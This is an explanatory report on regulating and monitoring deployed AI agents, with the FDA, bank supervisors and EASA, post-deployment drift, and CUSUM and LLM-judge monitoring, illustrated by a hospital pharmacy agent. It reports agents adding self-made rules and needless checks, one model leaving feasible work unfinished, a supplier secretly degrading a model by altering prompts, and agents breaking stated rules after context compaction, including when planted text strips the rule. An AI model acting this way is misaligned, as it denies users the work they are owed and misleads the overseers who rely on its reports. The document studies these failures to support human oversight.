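American law is more permissive about decision preparation. In 2016, Congress removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) lists four criteria that software must meet to avoid being classed as a medical device. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as those from a diagnostic test. It must work with medical information, support a health professional's decision and let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. CITI Program, a provider of research training, says that software for patients or their carers generally remains a device.

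The FDA has become more permissive about software that gives a single answer. In 2022, it treated software as a device if it offered one specific solution instead of a list of options. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* reports that the FDA has removed this wording. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now intends to use enforcement discretion, meaning it won't apply device rules that it could apply. The blog calls the change "a bit confusing" because software that gives a specific treatment directive still fails the third criterion.

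The boundary also depends on what the software predicts. In an example summarised in Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from established clinical data can stay outside the definition of a device, but software that predicts an imminent event is regulated as one.

The enoxaparin file might well stay outside, because it draws on ordinary clinical information, shows its calculations, and follows a protocol that allows only one dose for a patient with that weight and kidney clearance. An agent that itself changed the order would be harder to keep outside, because it would no longer be supporting a professional's decision.

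The misleading version of the file might meet the same criteria, because a pharmacist could also review the basis of its recommendation. The criterion concerns whether a professional can check that basis, and the experiments on automation bias show that many won't. Where the exclusion applies, the FDA doesn't review the software as a device before a hospital uses it, so the hospital may be the only organisation that tests whether the files are complete.

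#### US bank supervision

Until November 2026, the written guidance for American banks did not cover AI agents. In April, *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced new guidance from three regulators. The guidance covers the development, validation and monitoring of quantitative models, but leaves out generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". It isn't enforceable, even for the models it covers. The regulators promised to ask for comments on banks' use of AI.

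The exclusion applies to agents that prepare decisions as well as those that act. An older statistical model that scores payments for fraud could fall within the guidance, while a language model that writes the analyst's file on the same payment would not. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks should still apply their general risk management to whatever the guidance excludes.

Examiners were asking about agents anyway. In June, The Daily Record (2026) reported that supervisors were asking about kill switches, human oversight, subcontractors and plans for failures. By October, they were asking how banks limit their agents, audit the agents' decisions and shut them down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, but they agree, and the later framework addresses many of the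 same topics.

The OCC published that framework on 4 November. It gives examiners 16 topics under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the topics include testing controls, keeping enough records to reconstruct important actions, and being able to suspend a system or reverse harmful actions. These resemble the abilities in the table of authority levels. However, the framework adds no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

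OCC examiners are to consider consequences, reversibility, autonomy and permissions, among other things. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) reports the OCC's example that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. Systems that release fraud holds are among those likely to get closer attention.

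This is sensible for most drafting, but it could lead examiners to underrate decision preparation. Suppose one agent releases held payments of up to $100, and another writes the files on which analysts release payments of $1 million. The second never starts a transaction, but it can do far more harm than the first if its files leave out a matching date of birth and the analysts rarely look further. An examiner would find this out by asking for the analysts' catch rate.

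Supervisors also don't want to stop banks from experimenting. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that another bank regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, has asked how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from properly controlled experiments. A bank that runs its agent in shadow mode, records the results and can switch it off has good evidence that its experiment is properly controlled.

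#### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) 2024 guidance on machine learning sorts AI into three levels by what it does for the person using it: assistance, teamwork with the person, and advanced automation. The first level includes systems that only help somebody understand a situation or choose an action. The guidance therefore covers an agent that only prepares decisions, whereas the American health rules can exempt one.

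The guidance covers the first two levels. EASA expects applicants to show that the training data suit the intended operating conditions, that the training process was sound and that users can understand the output well enough for their task. How much evidence they need depends partly on how serious a failure would be. A tool that suggests a route to a controller would need less evidence than one that helps keep aircraft apart.

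Its technical scope is narrower. It covers models that learn through supervised or unsupervised training and that developers freeze before approval. It leaves trial-and-error learning for later work, but the agent in Project Bluebird's case study learned that way, and suppliers commonly use a form of it to train the language models behind agents. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation. A company that wants to give controllers an agent based on a language model can use the 2024 guidance to plan its evidence, but can't assume that meeting the guidance will be enough for approval.

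## How do agents get worse after deployment?

An agent's work can get worse after deployment even if its model is frozen before approval, as EASA's guidance assumes. The cause can be a change in its servers, instructions, tools, cases or memory, or in the people around it. Drift is any change over time in an agent's inputs or behaviour, and some drift is harmless or even an improvement.

### The model and the servers that run it

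A supplier may change a model without changing its name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. A similar formatting change could disrupt the pharmacy even if every dose were right, because the ordering software might no longer find the dose in the agent's reply.

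A newer model can also be generally more capable but worse at finishing its work. According to *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a Russian news report, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 left feasible programming work unfinished in 6–13% of medium and hard test sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. In the pharmacy, a model with this problem might leave a growing queue of half-prepared files.

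Server faults can make an agent worse even when its model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults, which overlapped. The company published some percentages of requests affected, but not the number of requests.

| What broke | Requests affected | Duration on Anthropic's own service |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 5 August to 16 September |
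| A wrong setting made servers choose very unlikely pieces of text, such as Thai characters in an English answer | No share published | 25 August to 2 September |
| A compiler fault sometimes removed the likeliest next piece of text from consideration | No share published | 25 or 26 August to 12 September |

The routing fault affected few requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic sent many more to the wrong servers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during this period had at least one misrouted message. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had much worse service than average. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting peaked at only 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

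An older workaround had hidden the compiler fault. Engineers removed the workaround in August, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. The fault then appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, including whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic says its evaluations didn't capture the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The evaluations were also noisy, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

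A benchmark can easily miss such a fault. Even if every misrouted answer were wrong, a fault in 0.8% of requests would lower the score by at most 0.8 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions with 80% success, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. But an agent makes several requests per case. If each pharmacy order took six requests and the faults were independent, the fault would affect nearly 5% of orders, or about nine a day.

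OpenAI found a similar fault when it investigated complaints about its coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* reports that some answers switched language mid-sentence because of a bug in how the software selected text, and that the bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

Suppliers can also limit a model on purpose. For two days after launching Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic secretly made it less effective at helping to develop advanced language models. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes the model's documentation, which lists altering users' prompts among the methods. Anthropic estimated that the limits affected about 0.03% of traffic. It withdrew them on 10 June and later called the secrecy a mistake (Infobae, *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic*, 2026). The limits weren't aimed at work like the pharmacy's, but they give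 hospitals a reason to require notice of new restrictions, as well as new versions, in their contracts.

### Instructions, tools, permissions and data

In spring 2026, Claude Code got worse although the model and its servers were working normally. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces users' complaints to three changes in the surrounding software.

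On 4 March, Anthropic lowered its agent's default amount of reasoning to reduce long delays. In its tests, this had made results slightly worse and waits much shorter. Users preferred the better results, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March, it released software that was supposed to delete old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug made the software delete reasoning again at every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

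The last change was an instruction, in place for four days from 16 April, to keep the agent's text between tool calls to 25 words and its final answers to 100 unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of testing had found no problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction. A similar limit on the enoxaparin file could remove the explanation of where each weight came from and leave the recommendation intact.

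The deletion bug passed human and automated code reviews. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. InfoQ (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff were using different builds from its customers. It also describes Stella Laurenzo's outside audit of 6,852 session files, which found that the agent had shifted from researching first towards editing first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but it describes similar symptoms.

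Loss of access to data may be harder to notice than a bad answer. If the agent's permission to read laboratory results expires, it may write "no recent kidney result" in a file that otherwise looks complete. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) describes the wider problem of information disappearing between components while each one reports success. The paper proposes ways to measure this but doesn't test whether they would detect faults in service.

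In *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, Levy and Berger (2026) address agents built by staff who aren't engineers. They recommend a "readiness contract", a list of conditions that must hold before anyone relies on the agent. Software checks these conditions on a schedule and after relevant changes. The table applies their nine classes of failure to the pharmacy.

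| Class of failure | Readiness check |
|---|---|
| Model | Confirm that the expected version is available and test the effect of any change |
| Tools | Call the stock checker and confirm that it returns every expected field |
| Retrieval | Search for the enoxaparin protocol and confirm that the current one appears |
| Permissions | Confirm that access to laboratory results is still active |
| Output format | Confirm that each file contains every required field |
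| Workflow | Check the last successful run and whether alerts reach anyone |
| Quality of answers | Rerun representative orders and compare the answers with what pharmacists expect |
| Ownership | Confirm that the named owner still holds the job and that staff know whom to contact |
| Governance | Check the agent's entry in the inventory, its version history and its audit trail |

The paper reports no results from using these checks on working agents. Levy and Berger built a prototype auditor from a language model and tested it on six scenarios they wrote themselves. The auditor's findings matched their expectations in all six, including two where the right answer was that the evidence was insufficient. This shows that the idea can be implemented, but it doesn't measure how many real faults the auditor would find or how many false alarms it would raise. An auditor that runs on a language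 model can also degrade in the same ways as the agents it checks.

A real-world example comes from the legal department of a large aerospace company, where staff had built an agent that handled sensitive work. When somebody asked how they would find out if it stopped working correctly, and who would be told, nobody could answer.

### The mix of cases

An agent can pass most of these checks and still make more mistakes because its cases have changed. Suppose the pharmacy's agent gets 20% of orders for dialysis patients wrong and 1.5% of all others. If dialysis patients account for 2% of stopped orders, its overall error rate is 1.9%. The hospital then takes over a neighbouring kidney unit, and their share rises to 15%. The error rate becomes 4.3%, although the agent handles each kind of order as well as before. Rerunning last year's representative orders wouldn't reveal the increase.

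An agent's overall error rate can also rise when the agent has not gotten worse. Suppose it handles 140 easy orders a day with an error rate of 0.5%, and 60 hard ones with an error rate of 5%. It averages 3.7 mistakes a day, an overall error rate of 1.9%. The hospital then improves its ordering software, and 100 of the easy orders no longer reach the agent. The agent now averages 3.2 mistakes on the remaining 100 orders, so its error rate has risen to 3.2% even though it makes fewer mistakes. Reporting the error rate for each class of order would show that the agent's performance has not changed.

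### The agent's context and memory

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When a long-running agent's history approaches the limit, the surrounding software usually replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction.

Suppose a pharmacist tells the agent one morning not to substitute soluble paracetamol on the heart ward, because soluble tablets contain a lot of sodium. The agent follows the instruction all morning. That afternoon, the software summarises the morning's work, recording which orders are still open but leaving out the instruction. The next time ordinary tablets run out, the agent substitutes soluble ones.

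*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often this happens in simulated sessions. Each session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. A long stretch of harmless work followed, and then a request that an agent would naturally complete by breaking the rule. Chen ran nine tasks three times on each of seven models, and a program checked whether the agent's final action was forbidden.

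No agent broke a rule when it could see the whole history. After the history was compacted once into a summary, agents broke a rule in 30% of sessions, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. In a wider set of compacted sessions, some with text planted to make the summary omit the rule, agents broke the rule 38% of the time when it was missing from the summary and never when the summary kept it.

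GLM-5.1 obeyed the rules in a long, uncompacted history, broke them in 60% of sessions when its summary left them out, and obeyed again once Chen restored them, so length alone doesn't explain the violations. But other work Chen cites finds that agents follow prohibitions less reliably as conversations get longer, even without compaction.

Compaction raised violations of an organisation's own rules by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety norms, such as not deleting a production database, by only 6. Models often refuse to break such norms even if nobody has stated them. The pharmacy's paracetamol rule is local, so the model wouldn't follow it by default.

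The effect of compaction also depends on where the rule is stored. In tests on three models, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which contains the operator's standing instructions and which the software preserved. Violations rose by 50 points when a user had given the rule in conversation, and by 45 when it came from the agent's memory. For rules outside the system message, Chen proposes "pinning", in which the software stores the rule separately and puts it back after every compaction. Pinning eliminated violations in the main tests, and agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. However, after receiving a message falsely presented as coming from the operator, agents broke the pinned rule in 17% of sessions.

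Chen forced a compaction in every session, with a tight word limit, and always followed it with a forbidden request, so the 30% isn't a forecast for real operations. Raising the summary limit from 15 words to 300 cut violations from 28% to 7%. But violations rose with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds, and an agent that works through a whole hospital shift might go through several.

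Agents can also accumulate rules nobody gave them. Infobae reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude sometimes makes extra rules for itself during long tasks and keeps them after they stop being useful. The company suggests asking the model to review these rules and drop any it no longer needs. After seeing one wrong patient weight, a pharmacy agent might start asking for a new weight on every order, including tablet substitutions. If it keeps notes between shifts, a mistaken note such as "Ward 6 always measures weights" could affect orders for months.

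### The people who supply and review the information

Staff adapt to an agent. If nurses on a busy ward discover that writing "weight confirmed" gets an order released faster, some may write it without weighing the patient. The agent reads the same words as before, but they are now less likely to be true. Staff turnover can have a similar effect, for example if a new nurse doesn't record whether a weight came from a scale.

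Reviewers may also check less carefully after months of seeing few errors. For an agent that errs in 5% of files, a fall in the pharmacists' catch rate from 60% to 40% adds as many uncaught errors as a rise in the agent's error rate to 7.5%. Common performance figures could even improve, because pharmacists who approve more files without checking them take less time and agree with the agent more often.

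### Sudden or gradual, everywhere or in one class

When an agent's performance falls suddenly, investigators can compare the date with the change log. If it declines gradually, no single week may stand out. Suppose an agent makes about 980 substitutions a week, with one wrong in the first week, two in the second, and so on. Each weekly increase looks like chance, but in the eleventh week the agent makes 11 mistakes. A hospital that compares each week only with the previous one could miss this decline indefinitely, so it also needs to compare current results with those from when it approved the agent.

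Degradation across all cases is much easier to see than degradation in a rare class. If the error rate on all 200 daily orders rises from 2% to 10%, wrong orders go from four a day to 20. If it rises to 10% only on the four high-risk orders, there is about one extra wrong order every three days, and the overall error rate rises to 2.16%.

A gradual decline in an agent's performance on a rare class of orders is the hardest to detect. At four orders a day, a clear trend takes months to appear, even if the hospital tracks that class separately. For these orders, the hospital needs to rerun a fixed set of difficult test cases at regular intervals and plant errors to check whether its pharmacists still catch mistakes.

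## Which monitoring detects degradation, and how quickly?

Monitoring an agent is hard mainly because the hospital often learns the right answer to a live order, called the ground truth, late or never. If a patient on enoxaparin bleeds, the pharmacy may hear about it days later, and the dose may not be the cause. If the patient doesn't bleed, nobody checks whether the dose was right. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, lists missing ground truth among the barriers to checking that a system still works. The pharmacy can pay people to establish the right answer for some orders, or watch for other signs that tend to change when answers get worse.

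### Six signals and how they mislead

| Signal | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of randomly chosen orders | The error rate on real cases | A small sample contains few rare orders, and auditors make mistakes |
| Fixed test cases, rerun daily | A change in the model, prompt or tools | They miss changes in the mix of orders, and go out of date when a protocol changes |
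| Later outcomes | Actual harm to patients | Outcomes are late and have many causes |
| Overrides and escalations | Disagreement between pharmacists and the agent, or orders the agent can't settle | Overrides also fall when reviewers stop looking |
| An AI judge | A rough grade for every order | The judge makes mistakes, and its supplier may change it |
| The agent's sequence of steps | A skipped check, even when the answer looks right | Harmless changes of method also trigger alarms |

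Audits give the most direct evidence. The auditor should work from the original record, because the agent's file may leave out the fact that matters, and should not see the agent's answer. The 20 orders a day that the pharmacy could send straight to a pharmacist for practice can also serve as an audit sample. The agent works on the same orders with its output blocked, and the pharmacy compares its answers with the pharmacist's that day. A second pharmacist then settles any disagreement, since the first may be wrong.

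Outcomes matter most to patients, but monitoring them is a poor way to detect degradation. Suppose that all 1,460 high-risk orders a year are for enoxaparin, and that 2% of patients on the right dose have a serious bleed, compared with 6% of those on a doubled dose. If the agent starts doubling one dose in ten, the expected number of bleeds rises from 29 a year to 35. Chance alone typically moves the annual count by about five.

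Overrides are easy to count, but a drop in the override rate is ambiguous. If the agent errs in 5% of files and pharmacists catch 60% of the errors, they override 3% of files. If the override rate then falls to 2%, the agent may have improved to an error rate of 3.3%, which would leave 1.3% of decisions wrong, or the pharmacists may now catch only 40% of the errors, which would leave 3% wrong. Seeded errors can distinguish the two explanations because they measure the catch rate directly. Asking staff for feedback helps less. A participant in one of NIST's workshops warned that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

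With fixed test cases, a change in the results can't come from a change in the orders. The software has to wipe the agent's memory of each test, or the agent may remember the answers. But if every test starts in a fresh session, the tests won't show whether the agent forgets an instruction late in a long shift, so some should replay a whole shift.

### How CUSUM works

Suppose the pharmacy audits 20 orders a day and the agent normally gets 2% wrong. If its error rate doubles to 4%, the chance that a day's sample contains no errors falls only from 67% to 44%. One day's audits provide very little evidence of the change, so the pharmacy needs a method that combines evidence over many days.

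The statistician E. S. Page published one in 1954, called CUSUM, for cumulative sum. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, describe how it works. The user chooses a normal error rate p₀ and a worse rate p₁ to detect. The score starts at zero and changes after every audited order:

new score = max(0, old score + z)

The detector keeps a running score and adds z to it after each answer, where p₀ is the normal error rate and p₁ is the worse rate it should detect. For a wrong answer, z = ln(p₁/p₀). For a right answer, z = ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)). With rates of 2% and 4%, an error adds 0.693 and a right answer subtracts 0.0206, so about 34 right answers cancel one error. The score usually stays near zero at the normal rate and tends to climb at the worse one. It never goes below zero, so a long good period can't hide a later decline. The detector raises an alarm when the score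 passes a threshold b.

A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but delays detection. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) sets b at the natural logarithm of the required average number of cases before a false alarm. If the pharmacy accepts one every 5,000 audited orders, or 250 days, this gives b = ln 5,000 = 8.52. The average delay after a change is then roughly

b / (p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)))

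The denominator is the average increase in the score per order once the error rate is p₁. If the error rate rises from 2% to 4%, the denominator is 0.00793, so detection takes about 1,070 orders, or 54 days. If the error rate rises to 10% and the detector is tuned to that rate, the denominator is 0.0843, and detection takes about 100 orders, or five days.

But this threshold is far too cautious for the pharmacy. The logarithm rule guarantees a minimum gap between false alarms, but the real gap can be much longer. With rates of 2% and 4%, a closer approximation gives one false alarm in nearly a million audited orders, or about 135 years of audits. The pharmacy can therefore lower the threshold until false alarms occur about once every 5,000 orders.

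| Rise to detect | Threshold | Average gap between false alarms | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 8.5 | about 980,000 orders | about 1,070 orders by the simple formula, 54 days |
| 2% to 4% | 3.4 | about 5,000 orders | about 335 orders, 17 days |
| 2% to 10% | 8.5 | about 160,000 orders | about 100 orders by the simple formula, 5 days |
| 2% to 10% | 5.1 | about 5,000 orders | about 56 orders, 3 days |

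If the agent handles 200 orders a day, a doubled error rate means four extra wrong orders a day. Lowering the alarm threshold cuts the number of extra wrong orders before the alarm from about 215 to 67.

These delays are averages, and a particular decline may take twice as long to detect. The averages assume a sudden change, accurate grading, a known normal error rate and independent cases. If the agent repeats one wrong substitution many times in a day, several of the errors may land in the same audit sample and trigger an alarm by themselves. The hospital should simulate its detector before relying on these figures.

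Detection speed also depends on p₁, the rate the detector is tuned to. A detector tuned to 10%, with a threshold of 5.1, would take about 450 orders on average, or a little over three weeks, to detect a rise to 4%, because its score still tends to drift back towards zero at that rate. A detector tuned to 4%, with a threshold of 3.4, takes 17 days. It also detects a rise to 10% in about 70 orders, only 14 more than the detector tuned to 10%. The pharmacy should therefore tune the detector to the smallest rise it would act on. Wang and Xie also describe running several detectors side by side, each tuned to a different change.

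### Auditing more of the high-risk orders

A random sample of 20 orders a day includes only about two high-risk orders every five days. If the error rate rises from 2% to 10% on those orders alone, the overall error rate rises only to 2.16%, which the detector tuned to 4% can hardly distinguish from normal. A separate detector for high-risk orders would need about 56 of them, which would take 140 days to collect by random sampling.

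The pharmacy could instead audit all four high-risk orders each day and choose 16 others at random, without increasing the number of audits. It would then collect 56 high-risk orders in 14 days, about four months sooner. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% among the other orders would take 21 days instead of 17.

The pharmacy can detect degradation a few days sooner if it accepts one false alarm every 1,000 high-risk orders, or one every 250 days. The average delay then falls to about 38 orders, or ten days. If pharmacists already decide high-risk orders from the original record before opening the agent's file, the audits only require the pharmacy to record the pharmacist's answer and the agent's.

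In *Who Drifted*, an experiment on monitoring language models, Li (2026) found the same advantage in separating classes. When quality fell slightly in one topic, a detector that combined all topics never detected the decline, even when a strong AI judge graded 30% of the items. Detectors that tracked each topic separately did detect it with the same amount of grading. Xie also lists subgroup error rates among the quantities worth monitoring.

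Separate samples change how the hospital calculates the overall error rate. High-risk orders now make up 20% of the audits but only 2% of the work. If auditors find errors in 10% of the high-risk orders and 2% of the others, the error rate across all audited orders is 3.6%. Weighting each class by its share of the work gives the true overall rate of 2.16%.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A language model can grade all 200 orders a day, but it will miss some errors and flag some right answers. Suppose it flags 80% of wrong orders (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of right ones (its specificity). If the agent gets 2% of orders wrong, the judge flags

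0.80 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.5%

If the agent's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the judge's flag rate rises by less than a quarter, to 8.0%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects for these mistakes with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Applied to error rates, it is

true error rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

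For the pharmacy, a flagged share of 8.0% gives (0.08 − 0.05)/0.75 = 4%.

The correction depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If it is actually 94% instead of 95%, an unchanged agent with a 2% error rate appears to have a 3.3% error rate. To estimate specificity to within one percentage point, the hospital would need about 1,800 correct orders graded by both the judge and people. Measuring sensitivity requires incorrect orders, and random audits find only about 100 of those in 250 days, so the hospital would have to test the judge on orders with known errors.

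*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrections become unstable when there are few human-graded cases, and that a judge's error rates may differ from one model to another. A correction that worked for the pharmacy's old agent may therefore be wrong after a model update, when the pharmacy most needs it.

Even so, the judge can detect degradation faster than human audits because it grades ten times as many orders. A CUSUM on its flags, set to give one false alarm every 250 days, would detect the rise from 6.5% to 8.0% in about 2,000 orders, or ten days. With 20 human audits a day, detection would take 17 days.

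This holds only while the judge stays the same. If its specificity falls from 95% to 93.5%, it flags 8.0% of orders even though the agent is no worse. Li proposes a way to tell whether the judge or the agent has changed. People grade a fixed set of cases, called anchors, before monitoring starts, and the current judge grades them again at regular intervals. The agent never processes these cases again, so if the judge's grades on them change, the judge has changed. In the pharmacy, the anchors could be old orders on which two pharmacists agreed.

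A second detector tracks the gap between the judge's marks and the human marks on the anchor cases. If it raises an alarm before the main detector does, or within a set number of cases afterwards, Li's rule attributes the problem to the judge. The software has to regrade anchors often enough to meet that deadline. Otherwise, a change in the judge would set off the main alarm, the second alarm would come too late, and the hospital would blame the agent.

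Li tested this with two real changes to a judge. When the judge's model changed from one version of Gemini to another, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When the judge received stricter instructions, the method identified it in 110 of 120 runs. The judge graded general text in these experiments, so they show that the method can work but don't establish how many anchors a pharmacy needs. The method also doesn't reveal errors that the judge has always missed.

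### How badly chosen detectors cry wolf

Li compared the method with what the paper describes as standard industry practice, which is to test the latest results at the 5% level every time a new one arrives. The standard practice raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. This is optional stopping again, since each repeat of the test is another chance of a false alarm. In another experiment, the standard practice raised 60 alarms, 16 of them before the change.

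Hospitals can also compare today's orders with those from a reference period, which needs no ground truth. A common measure is the population stability index, which calculates how far the share of cases in each category has moved. According to *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), this index raised false alarms on nearly all of 30 days when each daily batch contained fewer than 200 cases. The pharmacy's 200 orders are at this limit, and its four high-risk orders are far below it. Other tests raised fewer false alarms, and the stricter significance levels that statisticians use for repeated tests reduced them further but made real changes harder to detect.

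A plain count may be enough to detect large changes. When the hospital takes over a kidney unit, dialysis orders rise from about four a day to 30, and somebody can see that on the first day. The count doesn't show whether the agent handles these orders badly, but the pharmacy can use it to decide which orders to audit.

Detection also depends on the reference period used to set the control limits. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes fixed limits, calculated once from an initial period, from adaptive limits, which move with recent results. Adaptive limits suit a system whose normal behaviour changes, but they can move with a slow decline and fail to flag it. For error rates, the pharmacy should use fixed limits based on the results that justified approval. Adaptive limits are better suited to order volumes, which rise every winter.

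### When the answers still sound right

All these methods need correct answers for at least a sample of cases. Monitoring the quality of the agent's reasoning instead would take much less work. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested whether signs of poor reasoning appear before accuracy falls.

In the main experiment, a language model had to track something that changed, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses, over conversations of 100 turns. Each turn reported new events and asked a question with an exact answer. Şenol ran 30 conversations on each of three models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, and adjusted the difficulty for each model. In one arm the model saw the whole conversation so far, and in the other it saw only the latest turn and a correct summary of the current state that an ordinary program produced.

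When given the whole conversation, the models answered about 60% of questions correctly over the first five turns, but only about 10% after turn 20. Accuracy fell even when the questions did not get harder. When given the correct summary, the models answered between 65% and 71% correctly over turns 21 to 100.

The indicators of reasoning quality barely reflected this collapse. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with the whole conversation, the only model for which Şenol had all these measures.

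| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency (repeated attempts reach the same answer) | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence (each step fits the one before) | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability (repeated attempts use similar wording) | 0.94 | 0.98 |

A model working from the wrong stock figure can reason sensibly and still get the same wrong answer each time. Likewise, the calculations in the misleading enoxaparin file were all correct but used the wrong weight.

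Şenol also tested several standard detectors, including CUSUM, but none gave early warning consistently across the models, partly because one conversation contains too little data. For a model that is normally right 80% of the time, a simple test on 20 turns of a single conversation can reliably detect only a fall of about 24 percentage points or more. Combining six conversations at the same turn reduces this threshold to 10 points, and combining 18 reduces it to 5. If the detector makes repeated checks, the fall must be larger to be reliably detected.

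Şenol therefore recommends monitoring across conversations and storing the state of the task outside them. But the best combined detector still used the right answers, so pooling conversations doesn't remove the need for audits. The pharmacy could record how far into the agent's session each audited order came. After a month it would have about 600 audits. If the agent got 2% of orders wrong in the first half of its sessions and 8% in the second, the pharmacy would find about six errors from the first half and 24 from the second.

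The models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the tasks were mostly arithmetic. Şenol left out a newer open model, Gemma 4 31B, because it did too well on the hardest questions. The pharmacy shouldn't expect its agent to collapse after 20 orders, but the advice on storing the state is still easy to follow. The software can keep stock levels and open orders in a database and give the agent current figures for each order, instead of relying on the agent to keep track of them from the morning.

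### Watching the steps as well as the answers

In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) argue that stable outputs can hide a change in how an agent reaches them. In their example, an agent starts approving loans for new reasons that somebody could exploit, but its approval rate stays at 73%, so monitoring that rate would not detect the change.

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose converting the agent's written reasoning into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and comparing the average of recent cases with the average of approved ones. A moderate difference sends a sample to a human reviewer. A difference more than one and a half times the threshold, or a moderate one that persists, takes the agent out of service. They accept that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so they treat a shift as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a fault.

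One test separated ten healthy agents from seven altered ones without a mistake, but it used artificial numbers instead of real reasoning, and the alterations were large. A more useful result is that a threshold calculated from samples of the wrong size flagged about 90% of healthy agents in the most critical class.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, January 2026) combines 12 measures into one score, the Agent Stability Index. The measures fall into four groups: consistency of responses, use of tools, coordination between agents, and behavioural boundaries such as the length of replies. The index runs from 0 to 1 and signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

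Rath's paper reports that success fell from 87.3% in stable systems to 50.6% in drifting ones. These figures come from a simulation of 847 workflows with artificial labels for right and wrong answers, so they show what follows from Rath's assumptions, not how often real agents drift. The same limit applies to the paper's claim that three remedies together reduced drift by 81.5%.

The index could also hide serious problems. Rath calls the share of interactions that need human correction "the ultimate drift indicator", but it counts for only one-fifteenth of the index. If that measure reached its worst possible value while the other 11 stayed perfect, the index would fall only to 0.93. Even if all three measures of tool use fell to zero, the index would be exactly 0.75, still too high to trigger an alarm. A hospital that wants to use the 12 measures should set a separate alarm limit for each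 important one.

The pharmacy's logs allow a simpler approach. Before the agent recommends an enoxaparin dose, it should look up where each weight came from. Suppose it normally skips this step in 5% of high-risk orders, but in 40% after an update. A CUSUM would detect the change in about 12 orders, or three days, without anyone having to judge the doses. The change might be harmless, for example if a new tool returns each weight together with its source, and a pharmacist can check that in a few minutes.

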